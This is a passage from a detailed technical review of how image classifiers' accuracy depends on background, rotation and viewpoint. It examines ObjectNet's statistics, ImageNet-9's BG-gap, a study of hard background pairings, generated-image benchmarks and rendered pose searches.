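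The paper attributes most of the classifiers' loss of accuracy to its controls for room, rotation and viewpoint. One main piece of evidence is the gap in ResNet-152's accuracy between the best and worst conditions, which was 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints. The other is an experiment for which the authors made an exception to their own licence.

### Retraining on ObjectNet

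Fine-tuning means training a model further on a new set of images. Barbu and colleagues took a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer, which turns the network's features into scores for the labels.

| ObjectNet photographs per class used in retraining | Accuracy, 113 shared classes | Accuracy, all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
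| 64 | 50% | 31% |

Earlier research had found that training on eight photographs per class raised accuracy by about 37 points on average across eleven other image collections. On ObjectNet, the gain was 10 points. Barbu and colleagues concluded that ObjectNet is difficult because of its controls, not because of other details of its photographs, which they expected a network to learn quickly.

The two gains have different starting points, though. ResNet-152 had already learned the 113 classes from ImageNet, with more than a thousand photographs of a typical class, so eight more per class added relatively little. In the other collections, the network usually had to learn new classes, for which the first few examples help the most.

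Retraining only the last layer leaves the features unchanged, so it can do little if they don't distinguish a plate from a pitcher seen from above. The same would be true if dim light, blur or clutter made the features unreliable. The small gain from retraining therefore shows that ObjectNet is hard for features learned from ImageNet, but not that room, rotation and viewpoint make it hard.

### Two different comparisons

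Classifiers score 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but the two sets differ in much more than room, rotation and viewpoint. Workers took ObjectNet's photographs with phones in ordinary homes, often in poor light, and used objects they happened to own. ImageNet's photographs are mostly ones that people liked enough to put online. Randomizing room, rotation and viewpoint within ObjectNet does not remove these other differences.

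ObjectNet's random room assignments allow a fair comparison between its own photographs. A difference in accuracy between kitchens and bedrooms would therefore be an effect of the room, including its usual lighting and clutter.

A NeurIPS (2019) reviewer pointed out that the instructions did not control clutter or *occlusion*, where something covers part of the object, and that the staging introduces its own biases, such as hands holding objects at odd angles. The authors agreed in their response that people are more likely to hold some shapes when photographing them from certain angles. They argued that removing more biases would probably have lowered the scores further.

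All three reviewers also objected that objects and places are usually linked in the real world, so using that link can be sensible. The authors accepted that using it raises average accuracy, but said it is dangerous in applications such as driving, where a system most needs to work in unusual situations. The two sides disagreed about whether a classifier should rely on the background, but both could accept the same measurement of how much it does.

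### How ranking creates a gap by chance

The differences of 15, 20 and 15 points are the paper's most direct evidence about the controls, but the method used to calculate them inflates them. The authors computed ResNet-152's accuracy in each condition separately for every class, ranked the conditions from best to worst within the class, and then averaged over classes by rank. Even a classifier that ignores these factors would score higher at the top ranks than at the bottom, because chance alone makes some room come out best in every class. The authors expected such a classifier to score about the same at every rank.

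In the invented example below, a classifier has a 30% chance of recognising each photograph, whatever the room. The table shows how many of the 40 photographs in each room it gets right.

| Class | Kitchen | Living room | Bedroom | Washroom | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 15 | 10 | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Drill | 12 | 14 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| Pillow | 9 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 6 |
| Average | 12.0 | 12.3 | 12.0 | 11.7 | 5.3 |

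The averages for the four rooms differ by less than one photograph in 40 (under 2 points of accuracy), because good luck in one class cancels bad luck in another. The gap between each class's best and worst rooms averages 5.3 photographs, or 13 points. Luck doesn't cancel in this comparison, even with more classes, because ranking always puts each class's luckiest room in the "best" column.

The paper gives no estimate of this effect's size on ObjectNet, but its figures allow a rough one. The shared classes contain about 164 photographs each, or about 41 per room. If ResNet-152 recognises each photograph with a probability of 29%, its measured accuracy in one room has a standard error of √(0.29 × 0.71 / 41), or about 7.1 points. The highest and lowest of four random draws from a normal distribution are on average 2.06 standard errors apart. Even if the room makes no difference, the expected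 gap between the best and worst rooms is therefore about 15 points.

With about 55 photographs for each of the three viewpoints, the standard error of each accuracy is 6.1 points. Even if viewpoint had no effect, the highest and lowest of the three accuracies would differ by an average of 1.69 standard errors, or about 10 points.

These figures assume that every class is equally hard, but accuracy ranged from under 5% to as much as 80% across classes. Chance affects accuracy less in a class where the classifier is nearly always wrong. In a deliberately extreme case, half the classes have 5% accuracy and the other half 53%, which still averages 29%.

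| Condition | Chance gap, equally hard classes | Chance gap, very unequal classes | Gap in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 15 points | 12 points | 15 points |
| Three viewpoints | 10 points | 8 points | 15 points |

The estimate also assumes that the photographs in a class are evenly divided between conditions and that the classifier's successes are independent. Uneven division would make the chance gap larger, as would several photographs of the same object. The gap is also larger for small classes, and would be about 25 points between rooms for a class with 55 photographs, the fewest in any shared class.

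Luck sometimes hides a real difference instead of adding to it, so subtracting the chance gap from the paper's gap would understate the real effect. If luck and the real differences both follow normal distributions, the square of the paper's gap is the sum of the squares of the chance gap and the real gap. The real gap would then be about 11 to 13 points between viewpoints (for example, √(15² − 10²) ≈ 11) and 3 to 10 points between rooms. The paper's figures also look rounded to the nearest five, so the effect of the room could be as low as zero. ResNet-152 probably did depend on viewpoint, but the evidence that it depended on the room is weak.

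Rotation doesn't fit this calculation. With 50 rotations, each class has only about three photographs per rotation. By chance alone, the classifier would usually get all three right for some rotation and all three wrong for another, so the expected gap between the best and worst rotations is about 90 points. The paper doesn't explain its 20-point figure, which must come from larger groups of rotations or some other summary. The authors warn that some rotations have few photographs in a given class.

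#### Whether good conditions restore accuracy

Barbu and colleagues also report that accuracy mostly returns to ImageNet's level when they select only the better-performing conditions. One reviewer found this persuasive because it seemed to rule out other causes, such as lighting.

Choosing conditions by their results has the same problem as ranking them. Four rooms, three viewpoints and 50 rotations make 600 combinations, but a class has only about 164 photographs. Most combinations that occur would have a single photograph, so choosing the best-performing combinations would mean choosing photographs that the classifier got right.

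The response to the reviewers describes the selection differently. It says that the selected photographs had the same biases as ImageNet's, and that accuracy on them reached the human level. This would be much stronger evidence if the rule for what counts as ImageNet-like had been set before anyone looked at the classifier's answers, but neither document gives that rule.

The three gaps are also too small to explain the whole fall of 40 to 45 points if their effects are additive. Moving from average conditions to the best ones gains roughly half of each gap, or 25 points in total. That leaves 15 to 20 points for other causes, even without any correction for chance.

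#### Comparisons that avoid the problem

ObjectNet records the room, rotation and viewpoint for each photograph, so testing the controls properly would not be hard. One could average accuracy by room instead of by rank. With more than 4,600 photographs per room, chance would produce a gap of only about 1.4 points. But this could miss real effects that differ between classes, for example if classifiers recognize mugs better in kitchens and pillows better in bedrooms.

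It would be better to find the best and worst room for each class using half of the photographs, then measure the gap between them on the other half. A room that did well only by chance in the first half would have no advantage in the second. One could also choose the expected room for each class in advance, such as a kitchen for a frying pan. No published analysis of ObjectNet seems to use either method.

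Researchers have made such comparisons with other images. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) cites a finding by Abbas and Deny that networks do worst on objects rotated by 90 degrees from their usual pose, whatever the axis of rotation. These images are grouped by angle, so chance has no particular way to skew the comparison.

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022), Abbas and Deny tested the effect of the background using ObjectPose, a set of images in which the object and its background can be changed separately. When they replaced the background with plain grey, most models did worse, but the best ones improved. When they rotated the background and kept the object upright, the weaker models became somewhat less accurate and the strongest were unaffected. Dependence on the background therefore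 seems to differ between models, so a single figure for ResNet-152 would be a poor guide to the others.

### Cropping the photographs to the object

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, proposed another explanation for part of the fall in accuracy. ImageNet's photographs often show one object close up, while ObjectNet's tend to show an object in a room with other things around it. A classifier that must give a single label may then name a table instead of the teapot on it. Barbu and colleagues, however, describe their photographs as mostly centred on the object and often not very cluttered. Borji had no count of the objects per photograph to show which description is more accurate.

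To test the explanation, Borji drew a box around the object in all 18,574 photographs of the shared classes. He then ran six classifiers on the whole photographs and on the contents of the boxes. Accuracy was about 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes. For bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%.

The improvement over the original results was smaller, with cropping recovering about 10 to 15 points of the fall. Borji used his own code because the ObjectNet paper's was not yet available, and his accuracies on whole photographs were lower than those of Barbu and colleagues. He estimates that even if their code gained the full 30 points from cropping, a gap of at least 15 points would remain between ObjectNet and ImageNet.

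The gain Borji found from cropping could have more than one cause. Cropping removes competing objects, but it also removes the room, which is one of ObjectNet's three controls, and makes the object larger in the frame. Some of the gain may therefore come from the background effect that Barbu and colleagues had in mind. Borji also compared cropped ObjectNet photographs with uncropped ImageNet ones. A matched control would crop both, although Taesiri and colleagues' tests with enlarged views suggest that ordinary ImageNet photographs would probably gain little.

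Clutter can't explain the drop in accuracy that remains after cropping. Rotation and viewpoint are plausible causes, but others are possible. While drawing the boxes, Borji came across objects in dim light, objects half covered by a hand, a fan blurred by motion, and pet food recognisable only by reading the packet. He also found wrong labels and photographs that were extremely hard even for a person, but he did not count either.

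Borji considered ObjectNet a valuable test despite these faults. In a later version of the work, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), he wrote that one reason to study it was that most earlier research on such failures used variations of ImageNet, which may share ImageNet's biases.

### How long people need to see an object

Barbu and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to Borji, but four of ObjectNet's authors took part in a later study that also crops the photographs to the object. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) asked whether people also find ObjectNet harder than ImageNet. If they did, part of the classifiers' drop in accuracy might reflect harder photographs.

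People recognise nearly everything given enough time, so the study measured how briefly they could see an object and still name it. The researchers took 2,500 photographs from each set, in 50 household classes chosen to be easy to tell apart. A participant looked at a cross for half a second, then saw a photograph for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A meaningless pattern followed immediately, to stop the brain from processing the image further. The participant then chose from a list of 50 object names, with no time limit.

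Viewers have no time to move their eyes in 250 milliseconds or less, so the researchers cropped the photographs to avoid testing peripheral vision with objects at the edge of the frame.

Removing 229 faulty images left 200,382 answers for 4,771 photographs. Seven people saw each photograph at each duration. The *minimum viewing time* is the shortest duration at which more than half of them recognised the object. This measure is rough for a single photograph, because one person's answer can change it, but it is more reliable when averaged over thousands.

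People found the two sets about equally hard. Slightly under 90% of the photographs in each were easy, and the mix of difficulty was very similar. Random rotations and viewpoints did not noticeably slow people down.

Classifiers did worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, and the gap between the sets was wider for photographs that people needed longer to recognise. In most families of models, larger versions improved on the easy photographs but barely on the hard ones. CLIP was the main exception and came closest to the human pattern. The study's models date from 2023 or earlier.

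These results make it unlikely that ObjectNet is simply a set of bad photographs. The models were probably tested on the same crops as the people, and if so, clutter cannot fully explain the models' errors either. Something about how the objects look in ObjectNet makes them hard for classifiers to recognize, but not for people. Pose and viewpoint are obvious candidates, though the study did not compare accuracy between ObjectNet's rotations or viewpoints. It provides little evidence about the effect of background, because cropping removed most of it.

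The researchers repeated the test in a laboratory with 12 people and 200 photographs. Given 10 seconds, these participants were almost always right, scoring about ten points higher than those online, who were probably more distracted. At 17 milliseconds, they were only half as accurate as the online participants, apparently because many home screens show an image for about twice as long as intended. These differences should not affect the comparison between the two sets of photographs, since both were shown under the same conditions.

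Mayo and colleagues also studied what makes a photograph hard for people to recognise. Easy photographs tend to show typical examples of an object, while hard ones more often have poor light, blur or something covering the object. For the ImageNet photographs, viewing times did not correlate with existing human annotations of 16 properties, including pose and lighting. They were, however, related to measurements from a ResNet-50. The network learned the photographs that took people longer to recognise later in training, and smaller changes to their pixels were enough to make it misclassify them.

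## Objects placed on other backgrounds by editing or generation

ImageNet-A and ObjectNet never show the same view of an object against two backgrounds. Pasting an object onto different backgrounds lets researchers compare how a classifier does on the same view against each one, as long as a matched control accounts for the flaws that pasting introduces.

### How ImageNet-9 is built

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues made ImageNet-9 for *Noise or Signal* by grouping 370 of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They used broad classes because their method needs a box drawn around the object, and too few photographs in the narrower classes have one. Each broad class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images.

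The researchers used only photographs with exactly one bounding box. The GrabCut algorithm then estimated which pixels belonged to the object. GrabCut makes mistakes, so the researchers checked the test images by hand and removed cut-outs that included a lot of background or missed the object.

The researchers also needed backgrounds without objects. They took the largest rectangular strip outside the object's bounding box, repeated it until it covered the whole image, and filled the box with the result. A neural network might have filled the box more convincingly, but it could have learned to add insects to flowers, which would put the object back. They also removed test backgrounds that still showed an object of the class, such as a second dog outside the box.

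| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Mixed-Same | Cut out and pasted | From a random image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Cut out and pasted | From a random image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Cut out and pasted | From a random image of the next class on the list |
| Only-FG | Cut out | Black |
| No-FG | Blacked out along its outline | Unchanged |
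| Only-BG-B | Whole box blacked out | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Whole box filled with the repeated strip | Unchanged |

### The BG-gap

The BG-gap is a classifier's accuracy on Mixed-Same, the matched control, minus its accuracy on Mixed-Rand. The subtraction removes the effect of pasting if rough edges and traces of the old background reduce accuracy equally on both sets. The reductions may not be exactly equal, because a thin rim of grass left around a dog, for example, is harder to see on another lawn than on the sea.

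Xiao and colleagues measured the gap for five classifiers trained on ImageNet. These are results from 2020.

| Classifier | ImageNet | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3 | 67.9% | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 points |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 77.2% | 95.6% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 points |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6% | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| Wide ResNet-50x2 | 78.5% | 95.8% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 points |
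| DPN-92 | 80.0% | 96.8% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 points |

ResNet-50's accuracy falls by 19.9 points from the original photographs to Mixed-Rand. It loses 13.9 of those points on Mixed-Same, where the background still fits the class. The other 6.0 points, the difference between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, are the BG-gap.

Pasting probably accounts for only part of the 13.9 points. Mixed-Same also replaces the object's own background with another from the same broad class. The class "bird" covers 52 ImageNet classes, so a duck's pond may be replaced with a garden fence. The BG-gap doesn't count any accuracy the classifier loses in this way, so it may understate reliance on the background.

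The BG-gap also understates reliance on background because some Mixed-Rand backgrounds come from the object's own class. If Mixed-Rand draws evenly from all nine classes, one background in nine does. The gap between same-class and other-class backgrounds would then be 9/8 of the BG-gap, or about 6.8 points for ResNet-50.

The test has 4,050 images, so chance could shift each gap by about two points either way. EfficientNet-b0 and ResNet-50 are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but EfficientNet-b0's gap is twice as large, a difference too big for chance to explain. In the paper's results, more accurate models tend to have smaller gaps, but ImageNet accuracy predicts an individual model's gap poorly.

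Xiao and colleagues also trained five networks on the nine broad classes alone, using all the ImageNet photographs of those classes. These networks had larger gaps, of 13 to 22 points. The ResNet-50 in this group had a gap of 14.3 points, compared with 6.0 for the one trained on all of ImageNet.

Training on all of ImageNet may help because a network must use features of the dog to tell 116 breeds apart. A test of this idea compared networks trained on the same photographs with either 9 broad labels or 144 narrow ones. The narrow labels reduced the gap by only 2.3 points. More training photographs of the same classes made almost no difference, so the advantage of training on all of ImageNet remains unexplained.

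*ImageNet-BG* (2025) is a larger collection for the same kind of test. It has 434,121 images, including unaltered ones, sorted by background and by five grades of quality from "bad" to "v good". If the grades reflect how clean an edit looks, a researcher can check whether accuracy still falls on the highest-graded images.

### Accuracy from the background alone

Xiao and colleagues trained networks on images without the object to measure how much information backgrounds contain about the label. These networks correctly labelled about 40% to 50% of the original photographs, compared with 11% for guessing.

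Part of this may come from the object's size, because a black or filled box shows roughly how big the object was. A network trained only on cut-out objects against black had no backgrounds to learn from, yet it scored about 23% on the background-only images, so the size of the box carries some information about the class.

These results show what a network can learn from backgrounds alone. The five ImageNet-trained classifiers scored much lower on Only-BG-T, between 12% and 21%. They could also have recognised places or objects in the backgrounds, since some of ImageNet's 1,000 labels describe these. Networks trained on ordinary photographs of the nine broad classes scored 42% to 46%.

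The paper also reports that a network trained on the original photographs *requires* the background for about 35% of test images, meaning that it classifies them correctly in the original but incorrectly in Mixed-Rand. Unlike the BG-gap, this comparison does not control for the effect of pasting. The network scored 86.0% on the original photographs, 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand. More than a third of the total drop in accuracy therefore occurs on Mixed-Same, where the background still fits the class, so the 35% probably overstates how often the network needs the right kind of background.

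### Training on random backgrounds

If objects appear on random backgrounds during training, the background no longer helps predict the label. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-50 on Mixed-Rand. They also trained networks on the other versions, including Mixed-Same, which serves as a control.

| Training images | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-gap | Only-BG-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
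| Original | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 20.2 points | 40.5% |
| Mixed-Same | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 23.0 points | 41.6% |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | −0.2 points | 14.6% |

Training on Mixed-Rand eliminated the gap and raised accuracy on random backgrounds by 18 points, but it lowered accuracy on the original photographs by about 13 points. Most of that loss seems to come from training on pasted images, because the network trained on Mixed-Same, where backgrounds still fitted their classes, also lost 11 points. Random backgrounds added only about two points to the loss.

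### The search for the worst background

The BG-gap is an average over random backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues also tested the worst case by searching, for each object, for a background that makes the classifier predict the background's class instead of the object's. For a dog, this could be a background from an insect photograph that makes the classifier label the dog "insect". They found such a background for 87.5% of the objects.

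This percentage depends on how many backgrounds they tried, which the paper does not state. If they used every test image from the other eight classes, each object had 8 × 450 = 3,600 backgrounds. Suppose each background succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^3600.

This equals 87.5% when *p* is about 0.06%, or one background in 1,700, so a classifier that almost never followed the background could reach the same figure.

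The real success rate was probably much higher. The paper reports that the most effective insect background made a ResNet-50 trained on the nine broad classes classify up to 52% of non-insect objects as insects. At least one insect background had this effect for 66.55% of those objects.

The successes were far from independent. All the other backgrounds together added only about 15 points to the success rate of the most effective one, so many backgrounds must have succeeded on the same objects. Some objects seem easy to mislabel on almost any insect background, while about a third are never labelled "insect".

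The search also has no control for pasting. The same ResNet-50 mislabelled about 10% of Mixed-Same, where the background fits the object. If one in eight of those errors matched a given wrong class, flaws in the images would produce that class about 1.3% of the time, roughly 20 times the rate needed to reach 87.5% with 3,600 independent attempts. Errors on pasted images are not independent, so this calculation doesn't explain the result, but the 87.5% may partly reflect pasting rather than the background.

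The average success rate per background would be easier to interpret. It would not grow with the number of backgrounds, and one could compare it with how often the classifier predicts the same wrong class when the object is on a fitting background.

### One hard pairing for many classifiers

Searching for the worst background for each object and model gives every model a different test, so the results are hard to compare. In the preprint *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Karl Li (2026) instead searched for one *pairing* to use with every model. A pairing assigns each kind of object a different kind of background, such as trucks on the sea and airplanes on buildings. Li tested whether the pairing that is hardest for some classifiers is also hard for other classifiers and on new photographs.

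#### How the images and classifiers were divided

Li took the images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined the objects. The eight kinds of object are car, bus, dog, truck, cat, airplane, horse and train. The eight backgrounds are sky, tree, concrete wall, grass, snow, sea, building and clouds. Each background is a square cut from a photograph, where one material covers at least 90% of the area and there is no outlined object.

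There are 100 cut-outs of each kind of object and 100 squares of each kind of background, all from different photographs. Li scaled every object to the same length and pasted it once onto each kind of background, which gave 6,400 composites in 64 combinations. The pairings differ only in how they combine the same 800 objects and 800 backgrounds, so a pairing can't be hard because its dogs are smaller or its buildings darker than those in other pairings.

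The 40 classifiers had ImageNet accuracies from 63.1% to 88.9%. Li ranked them by accuracy, paired neighbours in the ranking, and flipped a coin to assign one of each pair to the selection half and the other to the evaluation half. Each classifier had to choose among the eight objects. For each object, Li added up the probabilities of the ImageNet classes that belong to it, and took the object with the highest total as the classifier's answer.

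Eight objects can be paired with eight backgrounds, each used once, in 8 × 7 × 6 × … × 1 = 40,320 ways. The hardest pairing is the one on which the selection half had the lowest average accuracy. Li then compared the evaluation half's accuracy on this pairing with its average over 200 random pairings.

#### The compositing check

Random pairings control for much of the effect of pasting because they use the same cut-outs. Li also ran a *compositing check*, pasting each object back onto its own surroundings. Li left a classifier out of the main comparison if this changed its number of correct answers on the 800 objects by more than eight.

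The check measures only the net change, so changes in opposite directions can cancel. For each classifier that passed, pasting turned 3 to 11 right answers wrong and 3 to 16 wrong answers right on the new photographs. The check also can't detect a flaw that matters only on a different background, such as a bright rim that can't be seen against the original sky.

Rough edges on the objects seem to contribute little to the fall in accuracy. When Li softened the edges, the fall was 6.2 points, compared with 6.5 before. When Li trimmed one pixel from the edges, it was 6.8 points, compared with 6.6 before. The figures before the changes differ because the two tests used different groups of classifiers and baselines.

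#### The first photographs and the new ones

On the photographs used to choose the pairing, 18 of the 20 evaluation classifiers passed the check. Their average accuracy was 49.8% on random pairings and 42.4% on the hardest one. This suggests transfer, but both halves were tested on the same photographs, and the effect might not appear on others. If the building squares happened to suit airplanes unusually badly, both halves would do poorly on that combination.

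Choosing the worst of 40,320 pairings tends to pick one that looks worse than it is, just as ranking ObjectNet's rooms creates a gap by chance. Li estimated this effect by resampling the photographs 2,000 times. Each time, Li recorded the largest amount by which any pairing's measured fall exceeded its fall in the resample. This amount was at most 6.1 points in 95% of resamples. Subtracting 6.1 points from the measured fall of 7.4 points leaves a lower bound of 1.3 points.

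Li had decided in advance to count a fall as transfer only if its lower bound exceeded three points. The result from the first photographs does not meet that threshold once the bound is corrected for the search. The correction is cautious, since the corrected bound was below the true fall in all 240 of Li's simulations, when 95% would have been enough. Without the correction, the bound was below the true fall in only 41 simulations.

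The main evidence comes from 1,600 new photographs that were not used to choose the pairing. Fourteen evaluation classifiers passed the check on these photographs, and their average accuracy fell from 50.3% on random pairings to 43.7% on the hardest pairing. Li later repeated the test on a third set of photographs.

| Photographs | Evaluation classifiers | Fall in accuracy | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
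| First set, ignoring the search | 18 | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| First set, allowing for the search | 18 | 7.4 points | 1.3 points |
| New set | 14 | 6.6 points | 4.2 points |
| Third set | 20 | 7.1 points | 4.8 points |

Leaving out six classifiers on the new set hardly affected the result, since accuracy fell by 6.9 points across all 20. The result also didn't depend on how the coin flips divided the classifiers. Li divided them in 200 different ways, and the hardest pairing for one half always lowered the other half's accuracy on the new photographs, by 5.8 to 7.6 points.

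However, the full search may have been unnecessary. Li also tested whichever of the 200 random pairings was hardest on the selection half. It lowered accuracy on the new photographs by 5.3 points relative to the average of all 64 combinations, while the hardest pairing overall lowered it by 6.5. The 1.2-point difference could easily be chance.

Searching for hard combinations of individual images worked less well. Li matched each object in the first set with one background square so that the selection half of the classifiers made as many errors as possible. This lowered the evaluation classifiers' accuracy by 11.8 points on the first photographs, but by only 2.8 points when Li applied the same matches to new photographs in the same list positions. Most of what the search found was specific to the original photographs, whereas a pairing of whole categories still applied when the photographs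 changed.

#### Airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea

Two of the eight combinations account for most of the fall. The table gives the results for the 14 classifiers on the new photographs.

| Object | Background in the hardest pairing | Fall compared with random pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Building | 22.9 points |
| Truck | Sea | 13.9 points |
| Bus | Concrete wall | 6.9 points |
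| Cat | Grass | 6.4 points |
| Horse | Snow | 2.6 points |
| Dog | Sky | 1.3 points |
| Train | Tree | 0.2 points |
| Car | Clouds | −1.8 points |

Airplanes and trucks contribute about 70% of the total. When Li removed these two objects and their two backgrounds, the hardest remaining pairing lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, with a lower bound of 0.6. This is too little to count as transfer under Li's rule. The study is therefore good evidence that two combinations are hard for many classifiers, but much weaker evidence about hard pairings in general.

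Cars did slightly better on clouds than on their random backgrounds. This can happen because the search minimises the total over all eight objects and can use each background only once. If it assigns buildings to the airplanes, it has to give the cars a different background.

The number of ImageNet classes behind each object may also affect the results in the table. The label "dog" combines 118 classes, so a classifier can confuse breeds and still be correct, whereas "airplane" has only one. This can't be the whole explanation, because "train" also has only one class and its accuracy barely changed. That may be because classifiers recognised few trains on any background.

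The combinations that classifiers fail on are not always rare in COCO's photographs. Classifiers fail on trucks on the sea, which appears in only 2% of COCO's truck photographs, but also on airplanes against buildings, which appear in 37% of its airplane photographs. On the first photographs, the selection half's accuracy on cars was 9 points lower on the sea than on plain grey, but 19 points lower on grass and 21 lower on concrete walls. Yet grass appears in 32% of COCO's car photographs and the sea in 2%. The classifiers learned from ImageNet and other collections, where these shares may differ.

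Texture could also be a cause, since the windows and edges of a building may interfere with the outline of an airplane, while sky leaves it clear. Compared with plain grey, airplanes lost 51 points on buildings but only 4 to 6 on clouds and sky. This result fits both explanations, because sky is both smooth and the usual background for an airplane. Separating them would require backgrounds that are smooth but unusual, or familiar but cluttered.

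#### Whether the hardest pairing changes the order of classifiers

All the evaluation classifiers that passed the check did worse on the hardest pairing. On the new photographs, the drops ranged from 1.8 points for FocalNet-B to 11.5 for VGG-16. Classifiers with low ImageNet accuracy tended to lose more. The 15 evaluation classifiers trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes lost an average of 7.2 points, and the 5 with additional training data lost 4.6. The extra data may have helped, but these five were also among the more accurate classifiers, so other differences between the two groups could explain the gap.

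Li ran two tests to see whether the hardest pairing would change a ranking. The first used the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the composites, a relation called *accuracy on the line* when it is nearly linear. On the new photographs, the correlation was 0.87 over all 64 combinations and 0.93 on the hardest pairing, so it showed no sign of weakening. Li did not apply this test to the first photographs because it required a correlation of at least 0.8 over all combinations, and theirs was 0.76.

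The second test compared classifiers two at a time. On the new photographs, one classifier was reliably ahead of the other over all combinations in 79 of the 91 pairs. Li counted a lead as reversed only if the former leader was more than two points behind on the hardest pairing across the whole uncertainty interval. By this standard, none of the 79 leads reversed, nor did any of the 127 reliable leads on the first photographs.

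ReXNet-R was 2.1 points ahead of FocalNet-B over all combinations but 3.8 points behind on the hardest pairing. The interval for its deficit ran from 0.1 to 7.4 points, so the reversal did not count under this strict standard. With intervals this wide, a classifier would have to fall about six points behind for a reversal to count. The test therefore rules out large reversals among these classifiers, but not smaller ones.

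### Generated images

An image generator can draw the object and its surroundings together, which avoids cut edges and mismatched light. It can also show an object in a place where nobody has photographed it. But the generator may change the object along with the scene. A request for "a chair on a beach" may produce a deckchair, because many chairs in beach photographs are deckchairs. If a classifier fails on that image, the cause may be the type of chair rather than the beach.

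Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used adversarial filtering to build *ImageNet-D*. They kept generated images that several models got wrong, then tested a model that hadn't been used to select them. According to Li, these images lowered that model's accuracy too. As with ImageNet-A, this transfer to a new model doesn't show whether the images were difficult because of the background, the object's appearance or a flaw in the image generation.

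Filtering also raises the share of faulty drawings, just as it raises the share of wrong labels among photographs, so people need to check the images afterward. Someone asked "Is there a chair in this picture?" may accept a vague shape that they would not have called a chair unprompted. Asking people to pick a name from a list, as Mayo and colleagues did with photographs, is a stricter test and closer to the classifier's task.

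In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) gradually changed generated images along several *nuisance factors*, which are features that should not affect the label. This shows how strong a change must be before a classifier begins to fail, and it allows classifiers to be compared at the same strength of change. A set of images altered at a single strength measures performance only at that strength.

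The object has to remain recognisable at every strength of change to the scene, but stronger changes are more likely to distort it. Suppose a classifier's accuracy falls from 90% with no change to 60% at full strength, but people can no longer recognise the object in a fifth of the full-strength images. If the classifier gets all of those wrong, it is right on 60 of every 80 recognisable images, or 75%. Half of the 30-point fall would then come from images that no classifier should be expected to get right.

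Even recognisable generated objects can differ from those in photographs, for example in surface texture. One could control for this by using the same generator to show the object in its usual surroundings and measuring the difference in accuracy between the two settings, as the BG-gap does for pasted images. This would remove the effect of the generator's general style, but not of changes that occur only in the unusual scene, so the deckchair would still count as an effect of the beach. Real photographs of animals on common and uncommon backgrounds, such as those in CounterAnimal, avoid the generator, but the animals also differ in pose, size and lighting.

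## Rendered objects and the search for poses that fail

Rendering software works from a fixed three-dimensional model, so the object stays the same when the scene changes, whereas an image generator can alter it. The software is also fast enough to try millions of poses. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) used it to search for poses in which a classifier fails on objects it normally recognises.

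### How the search works

Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 textured 3D models and kept the best 30, each from a different ImageNet class. Twenty are vehicles, such as a school bus and a fire engine. The rest are mostly objects a self-driving car might encounter, such as a traffic light or a park bench.

Six numbers describe a pose. Three are angles: *yaw* turns an upright bus to face another direction, *pitch* tips it forwards or backwards, and *roll* tips it onto its side. The other three move the bus left or right, up or down, and closer or farther away. The light, the camera and a plain grey background stay the same.

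The search aims for a particular wrong label, *t*. If *R*(*w*) is the image of the object in pose *w*, and *f*ₜ is the probability that the classifier gives to label *t*, the goal is to find

*w*\* = arg max *f*ₜ(*R*(*w*)),

which is the pose in which the classifier is most confident that the bus is, for example, an accordion. The classifier was Inception-v3, a convolutional network with a top-1 accuracy of 77.45% on ImageNet.

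Alcorn and colleagues compared three ways to search:

- Random search tries random poses and keeps the best one.
- The *finite-difference* method nudges one parameter slightly up and slightly down, renders both images and compares the results. After doing this for every parameter, it moves the object in the direction that makes the wrong label more probable.
- A *differentiable renderer* calculates that direction directly. Ordinary renderers can't, because a pixel at the edge of the bus switches abruptly from bus to background. The differentiable one replaces the switch with a gradual change.

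For each object, the targets were the 50 wrong labels that the classifier gave most often for random poses. Each trial started from the best of 300 random poses and ran for 100 steps. The table gives medians.

| Method | Trials that reached the target label | Highest probability of the target label |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 78% | 0.29 |
| Finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

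Finite differences did best but needed more images. The method represents each angle by its sine and cosine, which makes nine parameters in total, and one step takes 18 renders, two for each parameter. If a step of random search takes only one render, finite differences had an advantage in the comparison. The differentiable renderer had noisy gradients and produced slightly different images, so Alcorn and colleagues do not consider its result directly comparable.

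### What the random poses showed

To test whether classifiers fail on rendered images simply because they look artificial, Alcorn and colleagues rendered each object upright from 12 directions and at three distances. Inception-v3 labelled 83.23% of these ordinary views correctly, better than its score on ImageNet's photographs. This figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers had chosen the 30 object models partly because Inception-v3 recognised them easily. Even so, the rendering itself is unlikely to cause most of the failures.

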